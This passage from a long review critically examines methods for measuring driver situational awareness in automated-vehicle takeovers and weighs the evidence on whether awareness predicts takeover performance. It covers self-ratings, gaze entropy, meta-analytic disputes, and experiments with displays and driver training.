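If the driver had felt less rushed and had rated their spare mental capacity 6 instead of 3, their score would be 15, although they would know no more about the traffic. Scores on this version can range from −15 to 39, and the two questions on understanding account for only 12 of those 54 points. Most of a SART score therefore reflects how the driver felt about their attention, including their spare capacity, which some takeover studies also measure separately.

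### Confidence or knowledge?

Endsley argues that self-ratings mostly reflect how confident people are in their awareness and how heavy their workload was. People cannot account for what they do not know they missed. A driver who never noticed the car on the left has no reason to doubt their understanding and might rate it 6, while a driver who saw the car but was unsure of its speed might choose 4 despite knowing more.

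Moens and colleagues summarise the evidence, mostly from a 2020 review by Endsley. Some studies found a moderate correlation between SART scores and those from SAGAT or SPAM, but most found no significant correlation. Self-rated awareness correlated with people's confidence, and SART scores correlated with their workload ratings. One study used a tool that scores the accuracy of people's answers separately from their confidence in them. SART scores in that study correlated positively with confidence and negatively with accuracy.

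The outcome of the takeover can also affect the ratings. Drivers usually fill in SART when they already know how the takeover went, so someone who got past the crash by luck may conclude that they understood the situation well. SART scores would then correlate with success even if awareness did not contribute to it.

Confidence is still worth measuring. A driver who realises that they have lost track of the traffic can look again, while one who wrongly believes they are following it has no reason to. But a study that relies on SART alone can't distinguish between these drivers.

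### Recording where the driver looks

An eye tracker uses a camera to work out where a driver's eyes are pointing, which gives researchers a continuous record without asking the driver anything. Eyes rest on one spot for a fraction of a second, called a fixation, and then jump to the next. Researchers can count the fixations on a mirror, time how long each one lasts, or add up how long the driver spent looking at the road.

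Moens and colleagues cite a review of driving studies in which distracted drivers made fewer and longer fixations on relevant areas, and drivers who spread their attention more widely were more aware. But the review did not state how the studies measured awareness.

Gaze entropy puts a number on how widely drivers spread their attention. The researchers divide the view into areas and work out the share of time, *p*, that the driver spends looking at each. The entropy, in bits, is:

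H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The sum runs over all the areas. Suppose a driver spends 70% of the time looking at the road ahead and 10% on each of three mirrors. The road contributes 0.7 × 0.515 = 0.36 bits and each mirror 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.33 bits, so the total is about 1.36 bits. The total would be 2 bits, the maximum for four areas, if the driver looked at all four equally, and 0 if they looked only at the road. The entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out where the driver was looking at a random moment.

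Stationary gaze entropy ignores the order of a driver's glances. *Quantitative Evaluation of driver's situation awareness in virtual driving* (2024) names a second common measure, gaze transition entropy, which captures how unpredictable the next glance is. A driver who strictly alternates between the road and the mirror, spending equal time on each, has a stationary entropy of 1 bit but a transition entropy of 0, because the next glance is always predictable from the current one.

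### Does spreading one's gaze go with awareness?

In *Exploring the Relationship Between Drivers' Stationary Gaze Entropy and Situation Awareness*, Ding, Murzello and colleagues (2024) tested this relationship in takeovers. Forty-eight drivers each went through eight simulated scenarios in which the car signalled them to take over and a hazard, such as a stopped vehicle or debris, appeared a few seconds later. The researchers divided the driver's view into six areas: the three mirrors, the centre of the road, the dashboard and everything else. After each scenario they asked two SAGAT questions. A fully correct answer earned one point and a partly correct one half a point, so total scores ran from 0 to 2 in half-point steps.

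The researchers calculated the entropy for three periods: the ten seconds before the takeover request, the time from the request until the driver noticed the hazard, and the time from then to the end. Entropy had a statistically significant relation to the SAGAT scores only in the last period, when drivers with higher scores spread their gaze more widely.

The relation has a very high R squared, 0.949, but the model was fitted to five averages, one for each possible score, rather than to individual takeovers. Averaging removes most of the differences between drivers, so entropy would probably predict the score for a single takeover much less well.

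The difference in gaze was also tiny. On Ding and colleagues' fitted line, entropy rises from about 0.97 bits at a score of 0 to about 1.07 bits at a perfect score of 2. The maximum for six areas is 2.58 bits. If a driver mostly watched the road and divided the rest of their time equally among the other areas, this increase would correspond to watching the road 83% of the time instead of 85%. The eye tracker could cause a larger change by assigning a few glances to the wrong area.

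A wide spread of gaze is not always a good sign either. As Ding and colleagues point out, a driver who has just received a takeover request needs to look mainly at the centre of the road, where most hazards appear. This may be why gaze entropy had no clear relation to awareness until the driver had found the hazard. After that, more aware drivers may have felt free to look around.

### Looking without seeing

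An eye tracker records where a driver looks, but not what the driver takes in. A driver who is still thinking about an email can look at the mirror and fail to register the car in it. This glance might look the same in the eye-tracking data as one from a driver who saw the car and judged its speed. Long fixations are especially ambiguous. A driver may look at something for longer because it is important or hard to make out, or because their mind has wandered.

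Drivers can also notice a large vehicle without looking straight at it, and they remember things for a while after looking away. They may still remember a car they last looked at three seconds ago.

For these reasons, several of the reviews that Moens and colleagues cover treat gaze as a measure of perception only. Gaze also changes with workload, emotion and the task. Pupil size is even harder to interpret because it also depends on lighting. One review found that it was related to awareness, but another found no significant correlation.

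### Estimating awareness from gaze and the body

Some researchers combine many such signals in a model that estimates awareness moment by moment. Zhou, Yang and de Winter built one from recordings of people who watched clips of motorway scenes and then recreated them, as in Lu's experiments. They combined each person's errors in the number, distance and speed of the cars into a score from 0 to 1. Using gaze and pupil data alone, their model estimated this score with an average error of 0.096. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.719 with the actual scores, accounting for about 52% of the variance.

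However, some of the model's inputs were totals, such as the number of fixations in a clip. People make more fixations in longer clips, and they also rebuild the scene better after watching them. The model's predictions may therefore partly reflect how long people had been watching, which a car could measure without eye tracking.

In *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Yang and Zhou (2024) added heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. They tested 67 people in a simulator but lost the data from 23 because of faulty sensors and simulator problems. Participants played Tetris while the car drove itself and took over when it signaled them to. Every 30 seconds, a phone prompted them to rate their own awareness from 0 to 3.

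The best version of the model missed these ratings by 0.71 points on average, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.78 with them. For comparison, always guessing 1.5 would give an average error of 1 point if all four ratings were equally common. The model's two most important inputs were the driver's age and knowledge of automated vehicles, ahead of every signal from the eyes or body. Each driver supplied about 37 ratings, so if the researchers split the ratings at random for testing, the model could have recognised individual drivers, as in the Delft study.

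The model also estimated higher awareness for drivers who looked at the game more often and lower awareness for those who looked more often at the centre of the road. Avetisyan and colleagues call this counterintuitive and suggest that the timing or length of the glances might explain it. Alternatively, drivers who felt in control may have kept playing, while worried drivers watched the road and rated themselves lower, in which case the model would be estimating confidence. Both this model and Zhou's are presented as predicting awareness, but Zhou's predicts what people can reconstruct and this one predicts what they report about themselves.

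### How far the methods agree

If all these methods measured the same thing, their results should correlate. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, reviewed 25 articles that had recorded signals from the body alongside SAGAT, SPAM or self-ratings. Moens and colleagues give the counts:

| Measures compared | Studies with a significant correlation |
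|---|---|
| Gaze and SAGAT or a variant | 4 of 10 |
| Gaze and SART | 3 of 5 |
| Heart activity and SAGAT | 2 of 3 |
| Heart activity and self-ratings | 2 of 3 |
| Brain activity and answers to questions | 3 of 3 |

The gaze figures are less encouraging than they look, because a study counted as positive if just one of its gaze measures correlated with the awareness score. A study that tests ten unrelated measures has a 40% chance of finding at least one correlation by luck. Gaze measures that people control, such as how often and how long they look at something, did better than blinking and pupil size. All three studies of brain activity had positive results, but that is too few studies to settle much.

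Durso and colleagues also tested whether each method predicted who catches errors, which they reasoned a good measure should do if awareness is a single thing. In other sessions, they planted errors, such as a pilot repeating an instruction incorrectly, and counted how many the instructors caught. When the instructors worked alone, no method predicted the number caught. When they worked with a partner, SAGAT accounted for 20% of the variance in errors caught and SART for none. SPAM accounted for 33%, but only through the time taken to pick up the phone, and the slower instructors caught more errors. With 12 people, any of these results could be due to chance.

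The methods measure different things, so weak agreement between them does not show which is wrong. SAGAT tests what a driver knows at one moment, SART records how the driver felt about a whole drive, and an eye tracker records where the driver looked, and so where their information could have come from. If a new display showed overtaking cars on the windscreen, drivers might feel less rushed and give higher SART ratings, answer SAGAT questions no better than before, and check their mirrors less because they no longer needed to. Researchers could then report that the display improved awareness, made no difference to it or reduced it, depending on the method they chose.

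## How well awareness alone predicts takeovers

If awareness matters to performance, people with higher awareness scores should tend to perform better. Researchers have tested this in driving, aviation, health care and the military. The simplest test is to correlate people's awareness scores with their task performance, ignoring everything else about them.

### Awareness and performance in all fields

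In a meta-analysis, Bakdash and colleagues (2021) statistically combined 678 results from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The average correlation between awareness and performance was 0.26.

A typical awareness score has a correlation of 0.26 with takeover performance, so it explains about 7% of the variance. It reduces the typical prediction error by even less, about 3%. If guessing the average takeover time for every driver gives an RMSE of 1.3 seconds, adding the awareness score would reduce it to about 1.26 seconds.

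With a correlation of 0.26, awareness predicts performance better than chance. If both follow a bell curve and you pick two people at random, the one with the higher awareness score will also perform better about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if awareness and performance were unrelated.

Individual correlations also vary widely around the average. Bakdash and his co-authors calculated that they could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.15 to 0.60. Awareness could therefore explain as much as 36% of the variance, or people with higher awareness could do slightly worse. Chance alone would not produce so wide a range, so the relation must differ between tasks, measures or groups of people, but the researchers could not explain most of the variation. The average correlation for each of the ten measures was medium at best, which by convention means about 0.3.

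Bakdash and his co-authors concluded that the major theories of situational awareness may need revising. That conclusion seems too strong for Endsley's model, in which good awareness only makes good performance more likely. But the result is a serious problem for anyone who uses an awareness score as a stand-in for performance, as some researchers do when they evaluate a new display.

A newer meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), combined 265 results from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024. It found a moderate positive relation between awareness and task performance, broadly in line with the earlier work. That finding rests on only some of the 265 results, because many of them concern seven factors that might influence awareness. Of these factors, the type of task had the strongest relation to awareness.

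### The dispute with Endsley

Endsley's 2021 review reported much higher figures. Objective measures of awareness predicted performance in 89% of studies, with an average correlation of 0.46. That correlation would explain 21% of the variance in performance, three times as much as Bakdash's average.

Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, argued that the difference comes from how Endsley chose which results to count. Most of the papers she used reported several correlations between awareness and performance. She gave a paper full marks if at least one of them was positive and statistically significant, and half marks if the best one narrowly missed significance. A paper with one significant result out of ten therefore scored as highly as a paper with ten out of ten. She then averaged only the correlations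 that had passed.

This procedure guarantees a fairly high average. The studies typically tested about 24 people, so a correlation had to reach about 0.34 to be significant on the one-sided test Endsley used, or about 0.27 to count as nearly significant. If the true correlation were only 0.1, some studies would still exceed these thresholds by chance, and their average would be above 0.27.

The 89% is less impressive than it looks, because a modest correlation could easily produce a figure close to it. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study of 24 people has a 41% chance of getting a significant result from a single test. If a paper reports three independent tests, which was about typical, the chance that all three fail is 0.59³, or 21%, so 79% of such papers would count as successes. Some papers reported many more than three tests, and near misses counted as half a success, which would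 raise the figure further. If awareness were unrelated to performance, three tests would yield a significant positive result only about 14% of the time, so Endsley's figure is decent evidence that some relation exists, even though journals prefer to publish positive results.

To see how much the selection mattered, Bakdash and colleagues reanalyzed 38 of Endsley's 46 papers, using all 241 correlations that the papers reported in detail. Just over half were not statistically significant, and the average correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Endsley had reported averages of 0.53 for questions asked at the end of a trial, 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. With every result included, the first two fell considerably, while SPAM's changed less.

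Even 0.29 may be too high. Bakdash and colleagues found that 14 of the papers had left out the results of 139 further tests or described them only as non-significant. Ten of the papers had also treated repeated measurements of the same person as if they came from different people, which can distort both the correlation and its significance. The researchers kept these papers so that they could compare like with like, and they stress that their reanalysis is not a full meta-analysis.

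Endsley was selective because awareness of one thing need not help with everything, and many studies measure only one or two aspects of performance. She asked whether any measure of awareness predicted any measure of performance in each study. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, repeat this argument in a defence of their profession. They object that Bakdash's work does not account for the logical links between particular aspects of awareness and particular aspects of performance, and they restate the figures of 89% and 0.46. They do not respond to the criticism that Endsley picked results by their significance.

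Endsley is probably right that averaging everything together hides some stronger relations. A driver's knowledge of the distance to the next exit has no obvious bearing on how hard they brake to avoid a crash. The reanalysis also offers her some support, because the true correlations appeared to vary within papers as well as between them, so the same experiment could contain both stronger and weaker relations. But researchers have to decide which relations are relevant before they see the results. For instance, they could predict that knowing about a car in the left lane will affect whether drivers pull out in front of it, and then report that correlation whatever it turns out to be. If they instead count only significant correlations as relevant, no result can count against the theory. The average correlation across all results, just under 0.3, is therefore the better guide.

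### Gaze before the takeover request

Unlike most of the tasks in these meta-analyses, a takeover lasts only seconds and starts when the driver may know almost nothing about the traffic. Several researchers have tested whether a driver's gaze before the takeover request predicts how the takeover goes. If it did, a car could estimate the driver's readiness before handing over control.

The clearest positive result comes from Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*. They tested 42 people in a simulator in Beijing but had to discard the data from 15, which left 108 takeovers by 27 drivers. While the car drove at 100 km/h, the drivers either watched videos and answered questions about them, or read the news and sent messages. The car then gave them five seconds' warning. In half the takeovers they had to leave at an exit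 ramp, and in the other half there was nothing special ahead.

The researchers combined three eye measurements from the last five seconds before the takeover request into one score. Larger pupils and longer fixations lowered the score, and longer saccades (the jumps between fixations) raised it. Drivers with higher scores pressed the takeover button sooner. The correlation was statistically significant, but the researchers do not report its size.

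The researchers also trained a model to classify takeovers by reaction time. It relied most on the eye score, which accounted for 29% of its total reliance on its inputs, followed by the takeover scenario at 18%, the non-driving task at 17% and age at 16%. These percentages are not shares of variance explained. The model classified 82% of the test cases correctly, but the test set was a fifth of 108 takeovers, or about 22, so it got about 18 right. The next-best model would have got 16. The researchers also split the takeovers at random, so the same driver could appear in both the training and the test data.

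A bigger problem is that nobody asked these drivers what they knew about the road. The researchers weighted the three measurements by how much each varied and how little it overlapped with the others, which requires no information about awareness. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the score is not a direct measure of awareness in Endsley's sense. It may instead reflect how absorbed the drivers were in their phones or videos. Pupils also shrink with age, and the drivers ranged from under 35 to over 60, so the score may partly reflect their age.

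Agrawal and Peeta (2021), in *Evaluating the impacts of situational awareness and mental stress on takeover performance*, used a more obvious measure of attention and a much larger sample. While the car drove itself, they recorded how often 134 drivers glanced at the road and what share of their attention they gave it. They also recorded heart rate before and after the takeover warning. Their outcome was an index that combined several measures of driving performance.

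Neither gaze measure predicted the index. This is more informative than most null results in this field. A simple test on 134 people has about an 86% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.26, the average across all fields, compared with 26% for a test on 27 people. Agrawal and Peeta used a more complex model, so the 86% is approximate, but they would probably have detected a correlation of average size.

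A larger rise in heart rate after the warning did predict a lower score on the performance index. Agrawal and Peeta treat the rise as a sign of mental stress, but a driver's heart rate may also rise because the takeover is already going badly. Heart rate before the warning, which the takeover could not have affected, did not predict the score.

In *Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers’ Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles*, Wang, Wang and colleagues examined gaze over a longer period. Each of their 42 drivers went through 21 takeovers with ten seconds' warning, and 812 takeovers in total gave usable data. The drivers had to leave the motorway, avoid a crash or slow down for fog. Before most of the takeover requests, they did memory, arithmetic or navigation tasks aloud, which left their eyes free. The researchers averaged each driver's eye movements and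 pupil size over the two minutes before each request. After each takeover, the drivers rated their workload and their trust in the automation.

Wang and colleagues analysed the data with a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions in which one measure can relate to another through a third. Gaze was related to takeover time and takeover quality only indirectly, through trust and workload. The size of an indirect relation is the product of the coefficients along its path. The coefficient was 0.29 from gaze activity to trust and 0.137 from trust to takeover time, which gives a product of 0.040. The path through workload adds 0.08 × 0.202, or 0.016.

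The total for takeover time was 0.056. If takeover times had a standard deviation of one second, a driver whose gaze activity was one standard deviation above average would take over about 0.06 seconds later. For takeover quality, the total was 0.024, toward better control. More gaze activity therefore went with slightly slower and slightly better takeovers, but both relations are too small to matter in practice. The direction of each step is also an assumption of the model, and the data would look much the same if, for example, trust affected where drivers looked.

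Wang and colleagues did not measure awareness or present gaze as a measure of it, but their result fits Agrawal and Peeta's. Gaze before the request might not predict a takeover well because what drivers see of the traffic soon goes out of date. In many experiments, the hazard is also not yet visible when the researchers record the driver's gaze.

### Awareness after the request

A better test would measure what drivers know once they have started looking at the hazard. Schwindt and colleagues measured this with SAGAT, and the scores did not correlate with takeover quality. But with 32 drivers, the study had only about a 30% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.26, which is fairly typical, so the result is compatible with both a correlation of that size and none.

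Meteier, Capallera and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Obstacle Type and Cognitive Task on Situation Awareness*, measured awareness in two other ways and got conflicting results. They tested 88 drivers, with an average age of 24, on a 20-minute simulated drive through a national park at 53 km/h. The car issued four takeover requests, each seven seconds before it reached a deer or frog crossing the road, or a motionless traffic cone or can. Drivers pressed a button as soon as they understood the situation, and were told to take over only if they thought the obstacle could do damage. After the drive, they looked at a picture of each situation and rated their awareness with SART.

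| Average result | Moving obstacle | Stationary obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated awareness (SART) | 18.2 | 22.4 |
| Time to report understanding | 1.86 s | 2.19 s |
| Time to take over | 3.59 s | 2.97 s |
| Sharpest turn of the wheel | 42° | 57° |

According to the SART scores, drivers were less aware when the obstacle moved, and they also took over later, as expected if awareness speeds up takeovers. But according to the button presses, they understood moving obstacles sooner and still took over later. Researchers using only one of these measures could have drawn the opposite conclusion from those using only the other.

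The SART result partly reflects how the questionnaire is scored, because an animal running across the road makes the situation less stable and so lowers the score even if the driver understands what is happening. The button records only when drivers think they have understood the situation, not whether they are right. An earlier experiment that Meteier and colleagues cite found the reverse of their SART result. Drivers in it rated their awareness higher for hazards moving in from the side than for stationary ones in front, although they gripped the wheel sooner for the stationary ones.

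The danger posed by the obstacle produced a similar mismatch. Drivers took longer to report understanding the more dangerous obstacles, the deer and the cone, than the frog and the can (2.18 seconds against 1.87). Yet they took over sooner for the deer and the cone (3.10 seconds against 3.46). Presumably they had little doubt that they should avoid a deer, but had to decide whether to brake for a frog. About 30% of drivers did not take over for the frog or the can. Takeover time in this experiment therefore includes a decision about whether to act, which may explain much of its disagreement with the awareness measures. The analysis of takeover times also covers fewer drivers than the analysis of understanding.

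Half of the drivers counted backwards aloud throughout the drive. They took control 0.62 seconds later than the others, but their awareness was no lower on either measure. Everyone had been looking at the road, so those who were counting may have seen just as much but taken longer to stop counting and act. If so, a non-driving task can slow a takeover without reducing the driver's awareness.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 18 drivers listen to music, watch videos or summarise the news aloud before taking over. Drivers generally rated their awareness lower and reacted more slowly after the more demanding tasks. But Liu and colleagues compared the averages for each task and did not test whether drivers who rated themselves less aware also reacted more slowly. The task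 could have lowered awareness and slowed reactions separately, much as the counting task did for Meteier's drivers. Moreover, on urban roads, drivers reacted most slowly after the videos, even though summarising the news was the most demanding task.

### How much depends on the hazard

The road situation may affect a takeover more than the driver's state does. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) tested 38 drivers in two kinds of takeover. In one, a pedestrian walked into the road and stopped. In the other, a crashed or stationary vehicle blocked the left lane. Before each takeover request, drivers either had no extra task, held a conversation or did a spoken memory task.

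With no extra task, drivers took an average of 15.1 seconds after their first steering or pedal input to pass the pedestrian or stop safely. With the crash, they took about 6.5 seconds less and braked harder for the pedestrian, at an average of 3.3 m/s² compared with 2.1. The conversation and the memory task changed the time by less than half a second, which could easily be chance.

Azimi and colleagues suggest that drivers find it harder to anticipate a moving pedestrian than to plan a path around a stationary vehicle. That would make awareness part of the explanation, but they did not measure it in this analysis. A simpler possibility is that a person walking into the road takes longer to get past, regardless of the driver's awareness. The comparison with mental load is also weaker than it looks, because drivers rated the memory task as less mentally demanding than having no task. The task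 may therefore not have increased their load.

If researchers combine pedestrian and crash takeovers in one analysis, the difference between the hazards might account for most of the variation in how long drivers take. Even a perfect measure of awareness could then explain only a small share of that variation. The same measure might do much better among drivers who all faced the same crash. A low correlation across mixed scenarios therefore does not show that awareness is unimportant in each of them.

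### First reactions, deliberate control and timing

The takeover studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| Study | Drivers | Measure and when it was taken | Outcome | Relation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 27 | Pupils and eye movements, 5 seconds before the request | Time to press the takeover button | Higher score, faster press |
| Agrawal and Peeta | 134 | Glances at the road while the car drove | Overall performance index | None detected |
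| Wang and colleagues | 42 | Eye movements and pupils, 2 minutes before the request | Takeover time and quality | Very small and indirect |
| Schwindt and colleagues | 32 | SAGAT, just before the automation switched off | Takeover quality | None detected |
| Meteier and colleagues | 88 | SART after the drive; button press after the request | Time to take over | Opposite directions for the two measures |
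| Liu and colleagues | 18 | Self-ratings after each takeover | Reaction time | Both generally worse with demanding tasks; correlation not tested |

The results so far do not show the pattern expected from Endsley's model, in which awareness matters more for deliberate control, such as choosing between braking and changing lanes, than for first reactions, which the takeover request alone can trigger. The clearest positive relation is between awareness and a button press. Neither Schwindt's SAGAT scores nor Agrawal and Peeta's gaze measures predicted how well people drove after taking over.

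That is weak evidence against the model, because the measures differ as well as the outcomes. Wan's eye score might predict the button press because it reflects how absorbed the driver is in something else, which would delay their response to a beep regardless of what they knew about the road. Wan and colleagues also cite Marti and colleagues (2022) as evidence that drivers with higher awareness and faster responses do not necessarily control the car safely and steadily. Wang and colleagues, who found no relation between takeover time and takeover quality, suggest but did not test that the time may depend more on how well drivers rebuild their awareness, and the quality more on their manual driving skill.

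The correlation between awareness and takeover speed could even reverse depending on when researchers measure awareness. Lu's experiments with video clips showed that drivers learn more about the traffic the longer they look. Suppose one driver turns the wheel two seconds after the takeover request and another after four. If researchers test each driver's knowledge at the moment of acting, the slower driver has had twice as long to look and will probably score higher, so awareness will seem to go with slow takeovers. If they test both drivers two seconds after the request, the one who takes in the scene faster will probably score higher and may also act sooner.

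In a fairer test, researchers would ask all drivers at the same moment about the same few relevant facts, such as which lane is blocked and whether the next one is free. They would then compare the answers with both the drivers' first reaction and their later steering and braking. They would also need about 114 drivers to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.26. Of the takeover studies in the table, only Agrawal and Peeta's was that large, and it measured where drivers looked instead of what they knew.

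## What happens when a display or training improves awareness

To find out whether awareness itself improves takeovers, researchers have to raise it in some drivers but not others and compare how they take over. Even a very large correlational study could not show this, because drivers who know more about the traffic may also be more experienced or less absorbed in their phones, and either could explain why they take over well.

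A car could raise a driver's situational awareness by pointing out what the driver has missed. In *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication*, Sester, Vollrath and Cheng (2021) compare such a system to a friendly co-driver who draws attention to the relevant vehicles and indicates what to do about them. They hypothesise that it would make takeovers safer and increase trust, but the paper only describes planned research. If drivers did take over better with such a system, it might be because they understood the traffic better or just because they followed the advice.

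### Mediation and moderation

A display might improve takeovers by improving awareness. Statisticians call this mediation. Suppose a display raises awareness scores by two points, and each extra point makes drivers act 0.2 seconds sooner. The display then saves 0.4 seconds through awareness, which is its indirect effect. If drivers with the display act 0.5 seconds sooner in total, the other 0.1 seconds is its direct effect, which comes from everything else the display does, such as prompting drivers to put their hands on the wheel.

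Moderation means that one factor changes the size of another's effect. For example, a display might help attentive drivers take over 0.4 seconds sooner but not help drivers engrossed in a film. Attention would then moderate the display's effect, even if the display didn't change attention. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing takeover requests on the windscreen in some surroundings and lower down in others. This makes sense only if the surroundings moderate the display's effect.

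Experiments usually give better evidence that a display raises awareness than that the awareness improves the takeover. Researchers choose who gets the display, so they can attribute a difference in awareness between the groups to it. But because they do not control how aware each driver becomes, the relation between awareness and takeovers is still a correlation that a third factor could explain.

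### A display that reveals what the car has missed

In *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), Wang, Yan and colleagues tested 48 drivers in a simulator whose automation failed silently, meaning it missed a hazard and gave no takeover request. The drivers had to watch the road throughout, as at SAE Level 2, so the results may not apply to a driver who had been watching a film.

The study used augmented reality, which lays graphics over the driver's view of the road. One group saw boxes around the objects that the car had detected. Another saw a green line showing where the car planned to go over the next three to five seconds. A third group saw both and a fourth saw neither. If the car missed a pedestrian, the pedestrian had no box or the green line ran straight through them. Each driver faced six failures, half of them with hazards that were hidden at first, and rated their awareness with SART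 after each one.

The boxes raised awareness ratings by 0.61 points compared with no display. The average awareness rating was 5.2 and the highest was 7. The green line mainly affected trust, raising it by 15.5 points when shown alone and by 20.8 when shown with the boxes. Trust ratings ranged from 0 to 91. Drivers who saw both graphics rated their awareness lower than those who saw only the boxes, perhaps because the two together cluttered the view.

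Drivers stepped in before the collision in 186 of 218 failures. The paper's abstract describes awareness as a "moderating factor" in the displays' effect on takeovers, but the analysis behind this conclusion tests mediation. For the boxes, the coefficient was 0.840 from display to awareness and 0.512 from awareness to stepping in, which gives an indirect effect of about 0.43. Adding the direct effect gives the total:

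| Display | Indirect effect, through awareness | Direct effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.431 | 0.009 | 0.440 |
| Green line | 0.327 | −0.342 | −0.015 |
| Both | 0.209 | −0.018 | 0.191 |

These figures are on the model's scale, where a higher number means drivers were more likely to step in. All three indirect effects were statistically significant, and none of the direct effects were. The researchers call this pattern consistent with full mediation, in which the displays help mainly by improving awareness.

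That conclusion seems too strong. The 95% confidence interval for the boxes' direct effect runs from −0.68 to 0.70, so the boxes could also have helped or hindered drivers considerably in ways other than raising their awareness. The green line's total effect is almost exactly zero. The line may have made drivers more aware but also more willing to rely on the car, although its direct effect could also be due to chance. Given this uncertainty, the displays may not have improved takeovers at all.

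Like other SART scores, these ratings partly reflect spare mental capacity. Drivers also gave them knowing how the event had ended, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge can influence the ratings. A failure to step in could therefore have lowered the awareness score, rather than low awareness causing the failure, and the mediation model could still give much the same results.

The researchers tested for moderation in a separate regression and found that the relation between awareness and stepping in differed between the displays. Their mediation model nevertheless uses the same coefficient, 0.512, for every display, so the indirect effects in the table may be too high for some displays and too low for others.

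By improving awareness, the boxes gave drivers only an estimated 0.17 seconds more before the collision. By comparison, drivers had 1.06 seconds more when the hazard was in plain view than when it was hidden at first, and 0.59 seconds less at night than by day. Muscle sensors showed that drivers were more likely to tense an arm or leg at night, yet they stepped in later and less often, so being physically ready to act was evidently not enough. The paper's results show lower awareness ratings at night than by day, but its discussion describes them as higher.

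A better-controlled experiment would use two displays that look alike and appear at the same time. One would mark a car about to overtake, and the other a car irrelevant to the driver's choice. Both would alert drivers and occupy their attention about equally. If only the first display stopped drivers from pulling out in front of the overtaking car, the likely reason would be that they knew about that car.

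### When awareness and reactions do not improve together

*Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* (Zhou, Luo and Kaner, 2025) measured awareness with SAGAT instead of self-ratings. Eighteen young drivers watched eight-second dashcam clips with one of three head-up displays added: a simple drawing of the car and its lane, a detailed animation that included other traffic, or graphics laid over the road. They pressed a key or clicked a mouse when they thought they should take over, then answered six questions about the frozen scene.

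The averages for two of the three levels of scene complexity were:

| Display | Correct answers, medium complexity | Reaction time, medium complexity | Correct answers, high complexity | Reaction time, high complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple drawing | 71% | 0.97 s | 64% | 0.78 s |
| Detailed animation | 59% | 1.73 s | 24% | 0.74 s |
| Graphics on the road | 80% | 0.77 s | 84% | 0.60 s |

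In the high-complexity scene, people who saw the detailed animation answered far fewer questions correctly than the others, but did not react significantly faster or slower. In the medium-complexity scene, awareness did not differ significantly between the displays, but people reacted about a second later with the animation than with the graphics on the road.

The table suggests that awareness and reaction time can change separately, but each figure comes from only six people. Within each scene, a different six people used each display, so one slow group could produce a large difference. Zhou and colleagues found no significant evidence that the displays' effect on reaction times depended on the scene. Their abstract also gives a p-value of 0.09 for the comparison between the animation and the graphics on the road, which is above their threshold of 0.05.

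Participants answered the questions after they had reacted, so those who reacted later had seen more of the clip. Nobody watched without a display, so the experiment cannot show that any of the three displays was better than none. It also did not measure workload or confidence. Participants reacted by pressing a key, which is much easier than steering around a crash.

Lu's video clips provide a clearer example of awareness improving without better decisions. When there was a hazard, people rebuilt the scene much more accurately after watching for nine seconds than after one, but longer clips did not reliably improve their choice of manoeuvre.

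Drivers may also act before using the extra time. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) describes an experiment by Walch and colleagues in which drivers watched a video until the car warned them of fog, either four or six seconds ahead. The longer warning made no significant difference, which suggests that drivers reacted to the request immediately, without assessing the situation.

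*Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021) came closest to changing awareness alone. Drivers played the game Fruit Ninja while a simulated car drove itself, and some received information about the road and traffic through vibrations. These drivers looked up less often than the others, which would have looked like lower awareness in eye-tracking data, but they answered more SAGAT questions correctly and seemed to do equally well at the game.

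Pandey did not test takeovers. A driver who relies on vibrations might start a takeover knowing more about the traffic, but with their eyes and hands still on the game. They could then choose a better manoeuvre but begin it later.

### Training drivers to take over

Training can improve awareness without adding anything to the car. In *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues divided 48 new drivers into three groups of 16. The first group learned only how to operate the automation. The second also learned about its limits, the effects of distraction and the driver's legal responsibilities. The third received all of this and practised takeovers four times, with feedback after each attempt. This group was told to stop the non-driving task and scan the surroundings, then take control, then keep watching the traffic while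 choosing a manoeuvre.

Each driver then took over four times on a simulated road with a 120 km/h speed limit, and had six or ten seconds' warning of roadworks or fog. Before the takeover requests, they did either arithmetic at their own pace or a memory task at a fixed pace.

Both of the other groups took over about 0.8 seconds sooner than the first group. The practice group also stayed an average of 0.11 m closer to the centre of the lane and rated their workload 2.4 points lower on a 20-point scale. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

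The researchers did not measure awareness directly, but they recorded how widely drivers scanned the scene before the takeover request. During the self-paced arithmetic, the practice group's gaze covered the largest area. The printed differences between the groups are inconsistent, because the second group is listed as 0.19 above the first and the practice group as 0.21 above the second, but the practice group as only 0.10 above the first. The order of the groups is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the differences.

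Two results suggest that wider scanning was not the main reason for the faster takeovers. The practice group looked at the mirrors more than the second group but took over no sooner. During the fixed-pace memory task, training did not detectably widen drivers' scanning, but the improvement in their takeover times was not detectably smaller there. With only 16 drivers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

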